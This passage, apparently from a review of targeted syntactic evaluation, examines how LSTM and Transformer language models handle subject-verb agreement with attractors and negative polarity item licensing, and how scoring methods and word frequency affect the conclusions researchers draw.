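The plain Transformer has the best average, and the LSTM-based design has the worst. GPST is two points ahead on agreement and seven behind on NPIs, so the order again depends on the phenomenon. These scores come from one model per design. The Transformer also predicted text better than UDGN and StructFormer, so UDGN's deficit of 6.5 points might be due more to weaker prediction overall than to its trees. UDGN also uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts, so its score isn't evidence about networks that process text from left to right.

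The researchers trained three copies of each tree-inducing design, differing only in the random seed, and the copies induced clearly different trees from the same English text. The three GPST copies, for example, produced trees with similarity scores of 16.4, 29.9 and 39.8 to the trivial pattern in which every phrase branches to the left. UDGN's trees matched only about a fifth of a standard parser's links between words.

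Natural sentences can be ambiguous, so some variation might be reasonable. To rule out ambiguity as the cause, the researchers also trained UDGN on bracket languages, where the correct structure is known. One of these languages imitates agreement, with two types of bracket, like singular and plural, and an unspecified type that matches either, as "fish" does in English. On this language, the three copies of UDGN recovered 49.5%, 47.6% and 78.4% of the correct links between brackets.

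On minimal pairs of bracket strings, the scores of copies of the same design never differed by more than three points, and nearly all models scored close to 100% on strings no longer than those in training. A network that had learned half of the structure scored about as well as one that had learned more than three quarters of it.

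## Subject-verb agreement as a test

A present-tense verb in English usually has two forms, and in most sentences several different rules lead to the correct one. A network can therefore score well on agreement without finding the subject. To learn which rule a network follows, an experimenter needs sentences where the candidate rules lead to different forms.

### Four rules for choosing the verb

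Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with its subject. Three simpler rules ignore phrase structure: the verb agrees with the first noun, agrees with the most recent noun, or takes the number that most of the nouns so far have. The table shows whether each rule predicts a singular or plural form for the next verb.

| Words before the verb | Subject | First noun | Most recent noun | Majority |
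|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | plural | plural | plural | plural |
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | plural | singular | tie |
| The keys to the cabinet by the door | plural | plural | singular | singular |
| The keys to the cabinet by the doors | plural | plural | plural | plural |
| In the drawer the keys | plural | singular | plural | tie |
| In the drawer the keys to the cabinet | plural | singular | singular | singular |
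| The keys that the man near the cabinets | singular | plural | plural | plural |

A single attractor can make the most-recent-noun rule fail, but the first-noun rule still works. The sentence with "doors" also has an attractor, "cabinet", yet all four rules give the correct verb. This fits Bhatt and colleagues' finding that extra nouns matching the subject raise accuracy. The last two rows are the only ones where the subject rule alone is correct. Such sentences are a minority in tests drawn from ordinary text because, as Kuncoro and colleagues found, the subject is usually the first noun even when several attractors follow it.

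A trained network may also mix the rules, for example by giving every noun some weight and recent nouns more. Its errors would then spread over many sentence types, so no single row of the table would be enough to identify the mixture.

### Agreement in Wikipedia sentences

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. An LSTM with 50 units read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. They trained it on 9% of the sentences and kept 90% for testing, so that the test set would include enough rare constructions to measure.

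Averaged over 20 training runs, the network got 0.83% of the verbs wrong. Another LSTM, which saw only the common nouns of each sentence in their original order, got 4.2% wrong. It had no prepositions, verbs or words like "that" to reveal the phrase structure, so the sequence of nouns alone is enough to get about 95% of the verbs in Wikipedia right. Two designs could therefore differ a lot in the grammar they learn and still have overall accuracies within a few points of each other.

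The full network made more errors when attractors came between the subject and the verb. With no noun in between, its error rate was 0.4% for singular subjects and 1% for plural ones. When the last noun in between was an attractor, the rate rose to 6.5% and 5.4%. With four attractors and no nouns in between that matched the subject in number, it was 17.6%, compared with 84% for the noun-only network. A network that always made the verb agree with the most recent noun would have got all of these attractor sentences wrong, so the full network wasn't following that rule.

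The network probably wasn't just making the verb agree with the first noun either. In sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a word like "that", and 25% with one that lacked such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The first noun is equally easy to find in all three types. The network seems to have relied on words like "that" to recognise relative clauses.

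Some errors had nothing to do with finding the subject. In "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed", most runs predicted a plural verb, although no plural noun comes before it. Linzen and colleagues suspect that the networks took "drives" for a plural noun. An agreement score therefore depends on both locating the subject and knowing its number. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) found in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* that models handle some nouns consistently better than others, and that a noun's frequency in text doesn't explain the difference. The choice of nouns in a test can affect the score.

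The training task made a large difference. A network trained to label whole sentences as grammatical or not had an error rate of 2.5%. One trained only to predict the next word had an error rate of 6.78%, higher than the noun-only network's, although the noun-only network had been trained directly on verb number. Even a language model with over a billion parameters got 28.5% of the sentences with a single attractor wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network needs more direct training than word prediction to learn agreement.

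Linzen and colleagues also compared the LSTM with an SRN that had the same number of units. The SRN made about twice as many errors regardless of the number of attractors. Linzen and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between the networks, although the SRN's error rate reached 60% with four plural attractors. The SRN also had about a quarter as many recurrent parameters, so gates may not fully explain the gap.

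### Nonsense sentences in four languages

In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They took sentences from annotated collections in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, and replaced each noun, verb, adjective and other content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine nonsense versions of each original. The tests covered several kinds of number agreement, including subject-verb and adjective-noun agreement, with at least three words between the two that had to agree.

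They trained language models on about 80 million words of Wikipedia per language, without any special training on agreement. For comparison, they also trained an LSTM that could see only a window of five words. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the five models with the best perplexity:

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense |
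|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 |

The LSTM did much better than chance on nonsense sentences, so word meaning can't explain most of its success. Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English model on the sentences used by Linzen and colleagues. It did far better than the billion-parameter model and came close to the network trained directly on verb number. The researchers attributed the difference to careful tuning but couldn't say which setting was responsible. The 2016 result therefore came from particular training runs and doesn't show the limits of what LSTMs can learn from predicting words.

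Nonsense sentences keep the original word order, so rules that pick the first or most recent noun work equally well on them. The LSTM limited to a five-word window scored within about three points of the full model in Hebrew and Russian. In Hebrew, the average gap between the words that had to agree was only 3.6 words, so the earlier one was often still inside the window. The window lowered accuracy most in English, but the English test had only 41 original sentences in two constructions. On subjects followed by a clause, accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonsense ones. On pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, apparently because some originals were ambiguous ("if you have any questions or need").

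Judgements by Italian speakers help to calibrate the scores. People chose the right form in 94.5% of original sentences and 88.4% of nonsense sentences, beating the LSTM by 2.4 and 2.9 points. Some errors that people and the LSTM share look reasonable. In an Italian phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", for example, both tended to attach "pedestrian" to "rules".

Across 68 LSTMs per language, those with lower perplexity also did better at agreement, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. This complicates comparisons between designs, since whatever improves prediction in general will probably raise the agreement score too.

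Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that recurrent networks build abstract grammatical representations without any built-in preference for syntax. Even if they do, they don't necessarily learn as people do. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, showed that such networks also learn number agreement in sentence structures that occur in no natural language and that people struggle to process.

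### Training only on sentences with attractors

A model can get easy sentences right by following a wrong rule, so one remedy is to leave them out of training. Linzen and colleagues tried a mild version of this, training only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb. Errors on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, but a similar change slightly raised errors in judging whether whole sentences were grammatical.

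Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020), in *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well*, went further and trained networks only on sentences with at least one attractor. They trained four designs on 97,842 such sentences and, separately, on the same number drawn from Wikipedia's natural mix, in which 93% have no attractor. They trained each design either to predict words or to classify sentences as grammatical, with five seeds. A network that learned from the hard sentences that a verb agrees with its subject should also do well on the easy ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sentences with no attractor and with three.

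| Network | Natural mix: none | Natural mix: three | Attractors only: none | Attractors only: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, language model | 98 | 78 | 89 | 95 |
| ON-LSTM, language model | 98 | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| GRU, language model | 97 | 73 | 87 | 94 |
| Decay RNN, language model | 96 | 36 | 83 | 91 |
| LSTM, classifier | 97 | 82 | 60 | 97 |
| ON-LSTM, classifier | 97 | 81 | 64 | 98 |
| GRU, classifier | 97 | 69 | 62 | 96 |
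| Decay RNN, classifier | 97 | 77 | 70 | 96 |

After training only on sentences with attractors, the classifiers got nearly all sentences with three attractors right, but only 60% to 70% of sentences with none, where guessing would get 50%. The language models' accuracy fell less, but they too became worse at sentences with no attractors, like "The keys are old", than at sentences with three. The probability they gave the right verb form relative to the wrong one also fell. On simple sentences, the LSTM gave the right form about 13 times the probability of the wrong one on average, compared with about 304 times after natural training.

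Bansal and colleagues reject the obvious suspicion that the networks had learned to make the verb disagree with the most recent noun. That rule would often have failed in training, because over 30% of the intervening nouns in the hard training sentences match the subject in number. It would also have scored zero on sentences without attractors, where the most recent noun always has the subject's number. The networks learned something subtler, but it was still too closely tied to the kind of sentence they had trained on.

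Only about 45% of subjects in the hard sentences were singular, compared with 67% in the natural mix, which would have made the networks less likely to favour singular verbs. This could explain part of the drop from 97% to 60% on ordinary test sentences, but hardly all of it.

On Marvin and Linzen's constructed sentences, the LSTM language model averaged 78% after either kind of training, but its accuracy on particular constructions changed. It fell from 99% to 86% on the simplest sentences and rose from 81% to 89% across a relative clause like "that like the chef". For the verb inside an object relative clause, as in "The authors that the chef likes", the LSTM fell from 79% to 63% and the GRU from 75% to 50%. A network that always made the verb agree with the first noun would score 50% there, because "authors" and "chef" differ in number in half the sentences. A network that guessed would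 also score 50%, but a drift towards the first noun is plausible given how often the nearest noun is misleading in training.

A network can therefore score well on attractors by overfitting to the construction used in the test rather than learning the grammar behind it. Comparisons between designs also depend on the training data. On sentences with three attractors, the Decay RNN language model was 42 points behind the LSTM after natural training but only four points behind after attractor-only training. Among the four classifiers trained only on attractors, the Decay RNN was the best on easy sentences and the LSTM was the worst.

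Bansal and colleagues also measured how similarly the networks represented the same 2,000 sentences. The networks fell into two groups according to their training data, whatever their design, and the ON-LSTM's representations were hard to tell apart from the LSTM's. At least in this setting, the mix of training sentences affected the outcome more than the ON-LSTM's ordering of units did.

### Longer sentences and deeper nesting

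A sentence can get harder because more words separate the subject from its verb or because more clauses nest inside one another. In natural text the two tend to go together. Lakretz varied them independently with an artificial grammar of made-up nouns and verbs, which carry number, and filler words, which don't. One probability controlled how often a clause contained another clause, and another how many fillers there were. SRNs, GRUs, LSTMs, ON-LSTMs and two designs with a built-in stack were trained to predict the next word, using training sets of a million words each. The test sentences had one to ten nested subject-verb pairs, with up to 32 fillers between neighbouring nouns and verbs.

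All six designs handled longer gaps than they were trained on, but did not reliably handle deeper nesting. With a single subject and verb, an LSTM trained on gaps of up to 16 fillers handled gaps of 32. The LSTM with a stack was almost perfect within its training range and handled longer gaps at up to three levels of nesting.

Average accuracy on deep sentences was sometimes above chance because the LSTMs tended to get the innermost verbs right, and some also got the outermost one right. The LSTMs did poorly on the verbs in the middle. The ON-LSTM and both stack designs showed the same pattern.

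Simple rules can get the innermost and outermost verbs of a nested sentence right without tracking its structure. In "The keys that the man whom the dogs chase holds are old", the most recent noun gives the right number for "chase" and the first noun gives the right number for "are". Neither works for "holds", which agrees with "man". A network that got the innermost and outermost verbs of a five-level sentence right every time and guessed at the three in between would average 70%. Someone who saw only that average might mistake it for a partial grasp of nesting.

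However, the networks weren't necessarily using those rules. In one LSTM, a single unit stored whether each of the three nouns in a three-level sentence was singular or plural, using a different scale of its activity for each noun. This is a compact way to store a stack, but it broke down when the gaps between the nouns and verbs grew. People have a similar weakness and tend to accept "The keys that the man whom the dogs chase are old", which is missing its middle verb.

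*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* compared an English LSTM with four sizes of GPT-2, a Transformer language model from 2019. The Transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are". With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", their accuracy on that verb fell below 50% in one condition, where the first and third nouns were plural and the second singular. In this condition, shown in the last row of the table of rules, every rule except the subject rule gives a plural. The LSTM fell below 50% there and also when the first and third nouns were singular and the second plural.

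All the models stayed above chance on the outer verb, although it is farther from its subject than the inner verb is. So distance wasn't the main difficulty for Transformers either, and the failure isn't specific to recurrent networks. GPT-2 is small and old by 2026 standards, so its errors don't show how current models behave.

### Errors in networks and in people

People also make agreement errors, and psychologists have studied in detail which sentences cause them. If networks made the same errors in the same sentences, that would be some evidence that they process sentences in a similar way. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen (2024) used LSTMs with 650 units per layer and the smallest GPT-2 to simulate six experiments done on people. They trained five copies of the LSTM from different starting weights. Below are eight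 effects known from people, and whether each kind of model reproduced them.

| Effect in people | LSTM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | yes | yes |
| Attractors in prepositional phrases cause more errors than those in relative clauses | no | no |
| Of two attractors, the one closer in the phrase structure causes more errors | no, the reverse | yes |
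| After "the boy or the girls", the verb leans towards the nearer noun | yes, weaker | yes, weaker |
| "The gang on the motorcycles" takes a plural verb more often than "the gang near the motorcycles" | no | no |
| An attractor causes more trouble after a preposition ("sat near the girls") than as a direct object ("sat the girls") | no | yes |
| A noun outside the verb's own clause can act as an attractor | yes | no |
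| Attractors hide errors more than they disturb correct sentences | yes | no |

The two kinds of model each matched four effects but had only two in common. The third row bears most directly on the choice between linear and hierarchical rules. In "The threat to the presidents of the company", "presidents" is closer to the verb in the phrase structure and "company" is closer in word order. A noun in the position of "presidents" misleads people more, while a noun right before the verb misleads the LSTMs more. GPT-2's errors followed the human pattern, but attention may not be the reason, because GPT-2 differed from the LSTMs in size and training text as well as in design.

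Arehalli and Linzen then trained the same LSTM architecture on different texts. Trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia, it made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, as people do. Trained on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, it did not show this asymmetry, and it made more errors with attractors in relative clauses than in prepositional phrases, the opposite of the human pattern. The two texts differ in both size and style, so it's unclear which difference was responsible, but the error pattern evidently isn't a fixed property of the architecture. Also training the LSTM to label each word with its role in the local phrase structure did not help with the two effects that depend most on structure.

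The scoring method also matters, because the same probabilities can make an LSTM look competent under one method and error-prone under another. Usually a model passes if it gives the right form a higher probability than the wrong one, whether the split is 51% to 49% or 99% to 1%. Arehalli and Linzen instead treated the probabilities as the chance of producing each form, so a model that gave the right form 51% would be wrong about half the time. On this measure, their LSTMs often made errors on more than 50% of trials with an attractor, while people stayed below 15%.

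### What an average hides during training

A model's average score can also conceal a change of rule. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed the Pythia models, a family of Transformers, through their training. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each size. The test sentences either had no attractor position ("The athletes know") or had a second noun in a prepositional phrase ("The athletes near the bike know"). That makes six conditions, depending on which nouns are singular (S) and which are plural (P). If the verb is "is" or "are", three simple rules would score as follows, in percent:

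| Rule | S | P | S, then S | S, then P | P, then S | P, then P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "is" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Most recent noun | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 67 |
| Subject | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models began close to the first row, almost always giving "is", the more frequent word, a higher probability than "are". Between roughly steps 128 and 512 of training, they moved towards the second row. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects, except before a singular attractor, and fell sharply on singular subjects before a plural attractor. All the conditions improved together only after that. Verbs like "admire" went through the same sequence with singular and plural reversed, because their plural form is more frequent.

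The average score barely improved, and sometimes dropped, until somewhere between training steps 256 and 512, and then climbed. Before that climb, the models had become much worse at some sentences they used to get right, but little of this was visible in the average. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs of words, then of longer sequences, though they call their analysis exploratory.

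They tested only Transformers and only attractors in prepositional phrases, so recurrent networks may not go through the same phases. If they do, an SRN and an LSTM trained on the same amount of text could be in different phases. The SRN's lower score would then reflect slower learning, not a lasting preference for the most recent noun.

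## Negative polarity items as a test

Linguists agree that an English verb takes the number of its subject, so agreement tests have clear right answers. The rule for negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "ever" and "any" is harder to state. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) splits it into three things to learn: which words are NPIs, which contexts license them, and what structural relation must hold between the two. A network that fails an NPI test may lack any of these, but only the structural relation bears directly on the choice between a hierarchical and a linear rule.

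### What licenses "ever"

The usual structural condition on licensing is c-command. In the tree of a sentence, a phrase c-commands everything inside its sister, the phrase it joins to form a larger one. In "No authors that the guards like have ever been famous", the subject "No authors that the guards like" is the sister of the predicate "have ever been famous", so the negative subject c-commands "ever". In "The authors that no guards like have ever been famous", the sister of the negative phrase "no guards" is "like", which does not contain "ever", so nothing licenses "ever".

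Linguists also dispute which expressions count as licensors. The most popular answer is that licensors create downward-entailing contexts, in which a claim about a general term implies the same claim about a more specific one. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", and "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is acceptable. "Mary ate cookies" doesn't imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies", and "Mary ate any cookies" is unacceptable. This connection may be psychologically real. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić et al., 2021) cites experiments which found that the more plausible people find such an inference, the more acceptable they find an NPI in the same context.

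However, every theory of NPI licensing has counterexamples. Questions license NPIs ("Did you see anybody?") but aren't downward entailing. On a rival theory, NPIs need a nonveridical context, one that does not imply that the statement inside it is true. This covers "Ann doubts that Bill ate any fish". But Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) point out in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* that "Only Bob ate any fish" is acceptable, although "Only Bob ate fish" implies that Bob ate fish.

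NPIs also differ in what licenses them. "Either", as in "She does not drink milk either", needs a negative context and is unacceptable in a question, where "ever" is fine. "Any" has a second use that needs no licensor, as in "Any cat hunts mice". A network can therefore get the structure of a sentence right and still fail because it handles a particular licensor or NPI incorrectly.

### The Marvin and Linzen test set

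Sentences that test these rules are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated them from templates. The simplest template combines "the" with a noun (author, pilot) and a verb (laughs, smiles) from fixed lists. A program produces every combination, once with the right verb form and once with the wrong one. Separate lists for people and things avoid sentences like "The apple laughs". Marvin and Linzen report about 350,000 pairs, but the counts in their results add up to about 337,000 and appear to be of single sentences.

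They trained three language models on 90 million words of Wikipedia: a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it; a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer; and the same LSTM also trained to label words with their syntactic roles. They also showed sentence pairs to 100 people recruited online, who chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. They excluded 16 people who made more than one error on ten easy pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

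| Test | LSTM | LSTM with labels | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: verb next to subject | 94 | 100 | 79 | 96 |
| In a complement clause ("The bankers knew the officer smiles") | 99 | 93 | 79 | 93 |
| Short coordination | 90 | 90 | 51 | 94 |
| Long coordination | 61 | 81 | 50 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 57 | 69 | 50 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 56 | 74 | 50 | 88 |
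| Across an object relative clause | 50 | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| The same, without "that" | 52 | 52 | 50 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause | 84 | 89 | 50 | 78 |
| The same, without "that" | 71 | 81 | 50 | 79 |
| Reflexives: simple | 83 | 86 | 50 | 96 |
| In a complement clause | 86 | 83 | 50 | 91 |
| Across a relative clause | 55 | 56 | 50 | 87 |
| NPIs: simple | 40 | 48 | 6 | 98 |
| Across a relative clause | 41 | 73 | 60 | 81 |

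On subject-verb agreement, the LSTM did well when the subject came right before the verb, but barely better than chance when a relative clause separated the two. Even in the easiest test, accuracy depended on the verb, at 100% for "is" and "are" but 60% for "swims".

On reflexives across a relative clause, the LSTM averaged 55%, but its accuracy depended heavily on whether the two nouns matched in number. It scored 82% when both were singular and 93% when both were plural, but 10% when the subject was singular and the noun in the clause plural, and 33% in the opposite case. A network that always matched the pronoun to the most recent noun would score 100% when the nouns matched and 0% when they didn't, so the LSTM was close to the linear rule. Particular words mattered here too. On simple reflexives, the LSTM with labels was always right about "himself" and "themselves" but scored 49% on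 "herself", which Marvin and Linzen suggest may be due to its lower frequency or to gender bias.

The NPI scores are odder, because the LSTM scored below chance on both tests. The 5-gram model chose the wrong sentence in 94% of the simple pairs, on which people were almost perfect.

### How the first word can decide a pair

A typical simple pair is "No students have ever lived here" and the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences, so the opening words affected the result. They suspect that the 5-gram model gave the second sentence a higher probability just because "Most students" is the more common opening.

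The table uses invented log-probabilities for two models to show how this can happen. Each entry is the logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, and the total is the logarithm of the sentence's probability. Values closer to zero mean higher probabilities.

| Model and first word | First word | students | have | ever | lived here | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "No" | −6.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 | −9.0 | −31.0 |
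| A, "Most" | −7.0 | −5.5 | −3.0 | −7.0 | −9.0 | −31.5 |
| B, "No" | −8.0 | −7.5 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −9.0 | −32.0 |
| B, "Most" | −6.0 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −7.0 | −9.0 | −29.0 |

Model A assigns "ever" the same probability after "No students have" and "Most students have", so it has no licensing rule. It still passes because it gives "No" a higher probability than "Most" as the first word. Model B has the rule, since it makes "ever" about 20 times as probable after "No students have" as after "Most students have". It fails because it gives the opening "Most students have" about 400 times the probability of "No students have".

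Marvin and Linzen saw signs of this in their LSTM. Its word-by-word probabilities suggested that it did distinguish the two sentences at "ever", but not by enough to outweigh the difference in probability between their opening words. They acknowledged that their NPI pairs were less successful than their agreement pairs. The same problem probably explains why so many NPI scores in the Decay RNN comparison fell below 50%.

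"Most" is also an awkward choice because it can license an NPI inside its own noun phrase, as in "Most people who have ever tried it", and Jumelet and Hupkes list it among the licensors. A network may therefore have learned from ordinary text to expect "ever" in sentences that begin with "most".

One remedy is to compare only the probabilities of "ever", in which case model A ties and model B passes. Another is to subtract the log-probability of a control sentence that has "always" in place of "ever". Suppose model B gives "always" a log-probability of −5.0 in both sentences and nothing else changes. The control totals are then −33.0 after "No" and −27.0 after "Most". Replacing "always" with "ever" raises the "No" total by 1.0 and lowers the "Most" total by 2.0. These changes differ by 3.0, which equals the gap at "ever" because the openings cancel out.

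### Intrusive licensors

A network that allowed "ever" after any negative word would also pass the simple pairs. Testing for structure requires a sentence with an intrusive licensor, a negative word that comes before the NPI but doesn't have it in its scope. The comparison also includes a sentence with no licensor. The table shows whether each rule makes "ever" likely.

| Sentence | Hierarchical rule | "Ever" after any negative word |
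|---|---|---|
| No authors that the guards like have ever been famous | likely | likely |
| The authors that no guards like have ever been famous | unlikely | likely |
| The authors that the guards like have ever been famous | unlikely | unlikely |

A network with no licensing rule would give "ever" the same probability in all three sentences. If "ever" is more probable in the grammatical sentence than in the one with no licensor, the network has learned something about licensors. If it is also more probable with an intrusive licensor than with none, the network is at least partly relying on word order.

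Marvin and Linzen compare sentences only in pairs. The ungrammatical sentence has no licensor in the simple pairs and an intrusive licensor in the relative-clause pairs. A network that fails on the relative-clause pairs could therefore be following the linear rule, or it could have no licensing rule at all.

Word frequency also affects the relative-clause pairs, where it partly favors the grammatical sentence. "That the" and "the chef" are more common than "that no" and "no chef", and Marvin and Linzen think this is why the 5-gram model reached 60%. The LSTM with labels scored 73% on these pairs and only 48% on the simple ones. This would be surprising if the scores measured only knowledge of licensing, since people found the relative-clause pairs harder.

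### Scope in the state of an LSTM

Jumelet and Hupkes studied the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. From a parsed collection of books, they extracted 112,299 sentences in which "any" or a related word such as "anybody" is in the scope of "not", "never" or "nobody". They rewrote each one without the negation, turning "Bill did not buy any books" into "Bill did buy any books".

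The LSTM gave the NPI a much higher probability in the original sentences than in the rewritten ones. This preference weakened as the distance between licensor and NPI grew, and in 47.2% of the sentences they were only two positions apart. The rewriting also changed the probability of the other words. Even with the NPI excluded, the original was more probable in 92.7% of cases, so the LSTM would have done well on a comparison of whole sentences even if it had learned nothing about NPIs.

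To test whether the LSTM's state contains information about scope, they trained a linear classifier on the state after each word. The classifier had to tell whether the word came before the licensor, was the licensor, was inside its scope, was the NPI, or came after the scope had ended. It was right for 89.7% of words. A classifier that used only the sum of the word vectors instead of the LSTM's state was right for 72.5%.

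The LSTM evidently records more than which words have occurred, but it could do this without representing phrase structure. In the three correctly labelled sentences that Jumelet and Hupkes print, the scope ends at a comma or at "and", which a linear rule could detect. A classifier's success doesn't show that the LSTM uses this information to predict the next word.

### Five verdicts on one model

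Different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) applied five methods to BERT, a Transformer that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. They generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of licensing context. Most sentences came in sets of eight that varied three things independently: whether a licensor was present, whether an NPI was present, and whether the NPI (or the word in its place) was in the licensor's scope.

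| Method | What BERT had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability judgement | Label single sentences, after extra training | Perfect on contexts it had trained on; 0.58 on simple questions when it had trained only on the other contexts (0 is chance, 1 perfect) |
| Absolute pair test | Label both sentences of a pair correctly | Weaker when the pair differed in licensor or scope |
| Gradient pair test | Rate the acceptable sentence higher | Nearly perfect in almost every context |
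| Fill in the blank | Give the right word the higher probability, without extra training | 76% to 93% when the blank was the NPI; much more variable when it was the licensor |
| Probing | Have vectors from which a simple classifier can read off each property | Near the maximum for the presence of a licensor, inconsistent for scope |

Of these methods, the gradient pair test is the closest to targeted syntactic evaluation, and its results alone would suggest that BERT's knowledge of NPIs was nearly complete. But it was also the easiest test, and its ceiling scores hid differences between contexts that the other methods revealed. Warstadt and colleagues recommend using several methods.

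Their scope test also has a gap, since a linear rule can pass the published example. The acceptable sentence is "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery", and the out-of-scope version begins "Those boys ever wonder whether". Because "ever" comes before "whether", a rule that an NPI must follow its licensor also rejects the second sentence. They therefore added 104 handwritten sentences from another study, some with an NPI that follows a licensor but lies outside its scope.

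English speakers agreed with the intended labels only 82.8% of the time, and less often for "any" (78.3%) than for "ever" (87.3%). When the licensor was a quantifier such as "every", speakers accepted the sentences labeled acceptable in only 55% of ratings. A model can therefore disagree with the labels without being wrong about English.

### Does an LSTM learn a general licensing rule?

A network might learn separately that "ever" goes with "no", with "rarely" and with "if", or it might learn a property these contexts share and apply it to new ones. Jumelet and colleagues tested which of these happens in two-layer LSTMs with 650 units per layer, trained on the same Wikipedia text as Marvin and Linzen's. They used Warstadt and colleagues' nine contexts and compared only the probability of the negative polarity item.

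For each of the nine kinds of licensor, they then removed from the training text every sentence in which an NPI followed a licensor of that kind and trained new LSTMs on the rest. Sentences with "rarely" but no NPI, for example, stayed in.

| Context (example licensor) | Accuracy, full text (%) | Accuracy, NPIs removed from this context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 88 | 81 |
| Conditionals ("if") | 80 | 65 |
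| Negative determiners ("no") | 93 | 89 |
| Sentence negation ("not") | 82 | 69 |
| "Only" | 84 | 74 |
| Quantifiers ("every") | 79 | 69 |
| Embedded questions ("whether") | 85 | 83 |
| Simple questions | 72 | 68 |
| Superlatives ("oldest") | 76 | 72 |

On average, accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The LSTMs thus relied partly on having seen NPIs with particular licensors, but they also extended licensing to contexts where they had never seen an NPI.

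The common property seems related to downward entailment, which Jumelet and colleagues call downward monotonicity. From the LSTM's state, a linear classifier classified contexts as downward entailing or not with 97% accuracy, and with 95% accuracy in LSTMs trained on text without any NPIs. Jumelet and colleagues then ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how similar their output vectors were to the classifier's weights. The median rank of 11 NPIs was ninth, so the LSTM was using much the same information as the classifier to predict NPIs.

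This is good evidence that the LSTM learned a general rule about licensors, but it doesn't show that the LSTM learned about scope. The two sentences in each pair differed in the licensor, as in "A lady rarely ever" and "A lady sometimes ever", and neither had a licensor in the wrong position. An LSTM that allowed "ever" anywhere after a downward-entailing word would do just as well.

Larger Transformers may not have a single rule for NPIs either. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, ran models on pairs of sentences, copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, and measured how the prediction changed. In the Pythia and Gemma 3 models, the same few attention components linked words like "who" to the position they belong to in several constructions. For NPIs, the important components differed between licensing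 contexts. The LSTM results are partly consistent with this. When Jumelet and colleagues tested their classifier on a kind of context it had not trained on, its accuracy ranged from 97% for negative determiners to 66% for superlatives.

### NPI pairs in 2026

Newer tests show that word frequency is a problem beyond Marvin and Linzen's templates. For *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) made 12,866 pairs in 33 languages by removing or replacing licensors, mostly in naturally occurring sentences. They compared whole sentences. A 5-gram model's accuracy averaged 63.2%, but was 32.6% in Norwegian Bokmål and 89.5% in Finnish.

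Twelve multilingual Transformers averaged 94.5% accuracy on pairs that the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on the others. Whether the 5-gram model got a pair right predicted the Transformers' errors better than any other property Güven and colleagues examined. The gap shrank with size within each family of models, falling in Gemma 3 from 13.1 points at 1 billion parameters to 2.8 at 27 billion. Small networks, which include nearly all the recurrent ones in this field, are therefore likely to be especially sensitive to how well word sequences alone predict the answer.

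In *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, Tang (2026) removed most of this influence by subtracting a control sentence, much as in the example with "always". Tang compared English "any" with Mandarin *shénme*, which usually means "what" but can mean "something" in certain contexts. "Perhaps" licenses that meaning in Mandarin, but "Perhaps Tom bought anything" is unacceptable in English.

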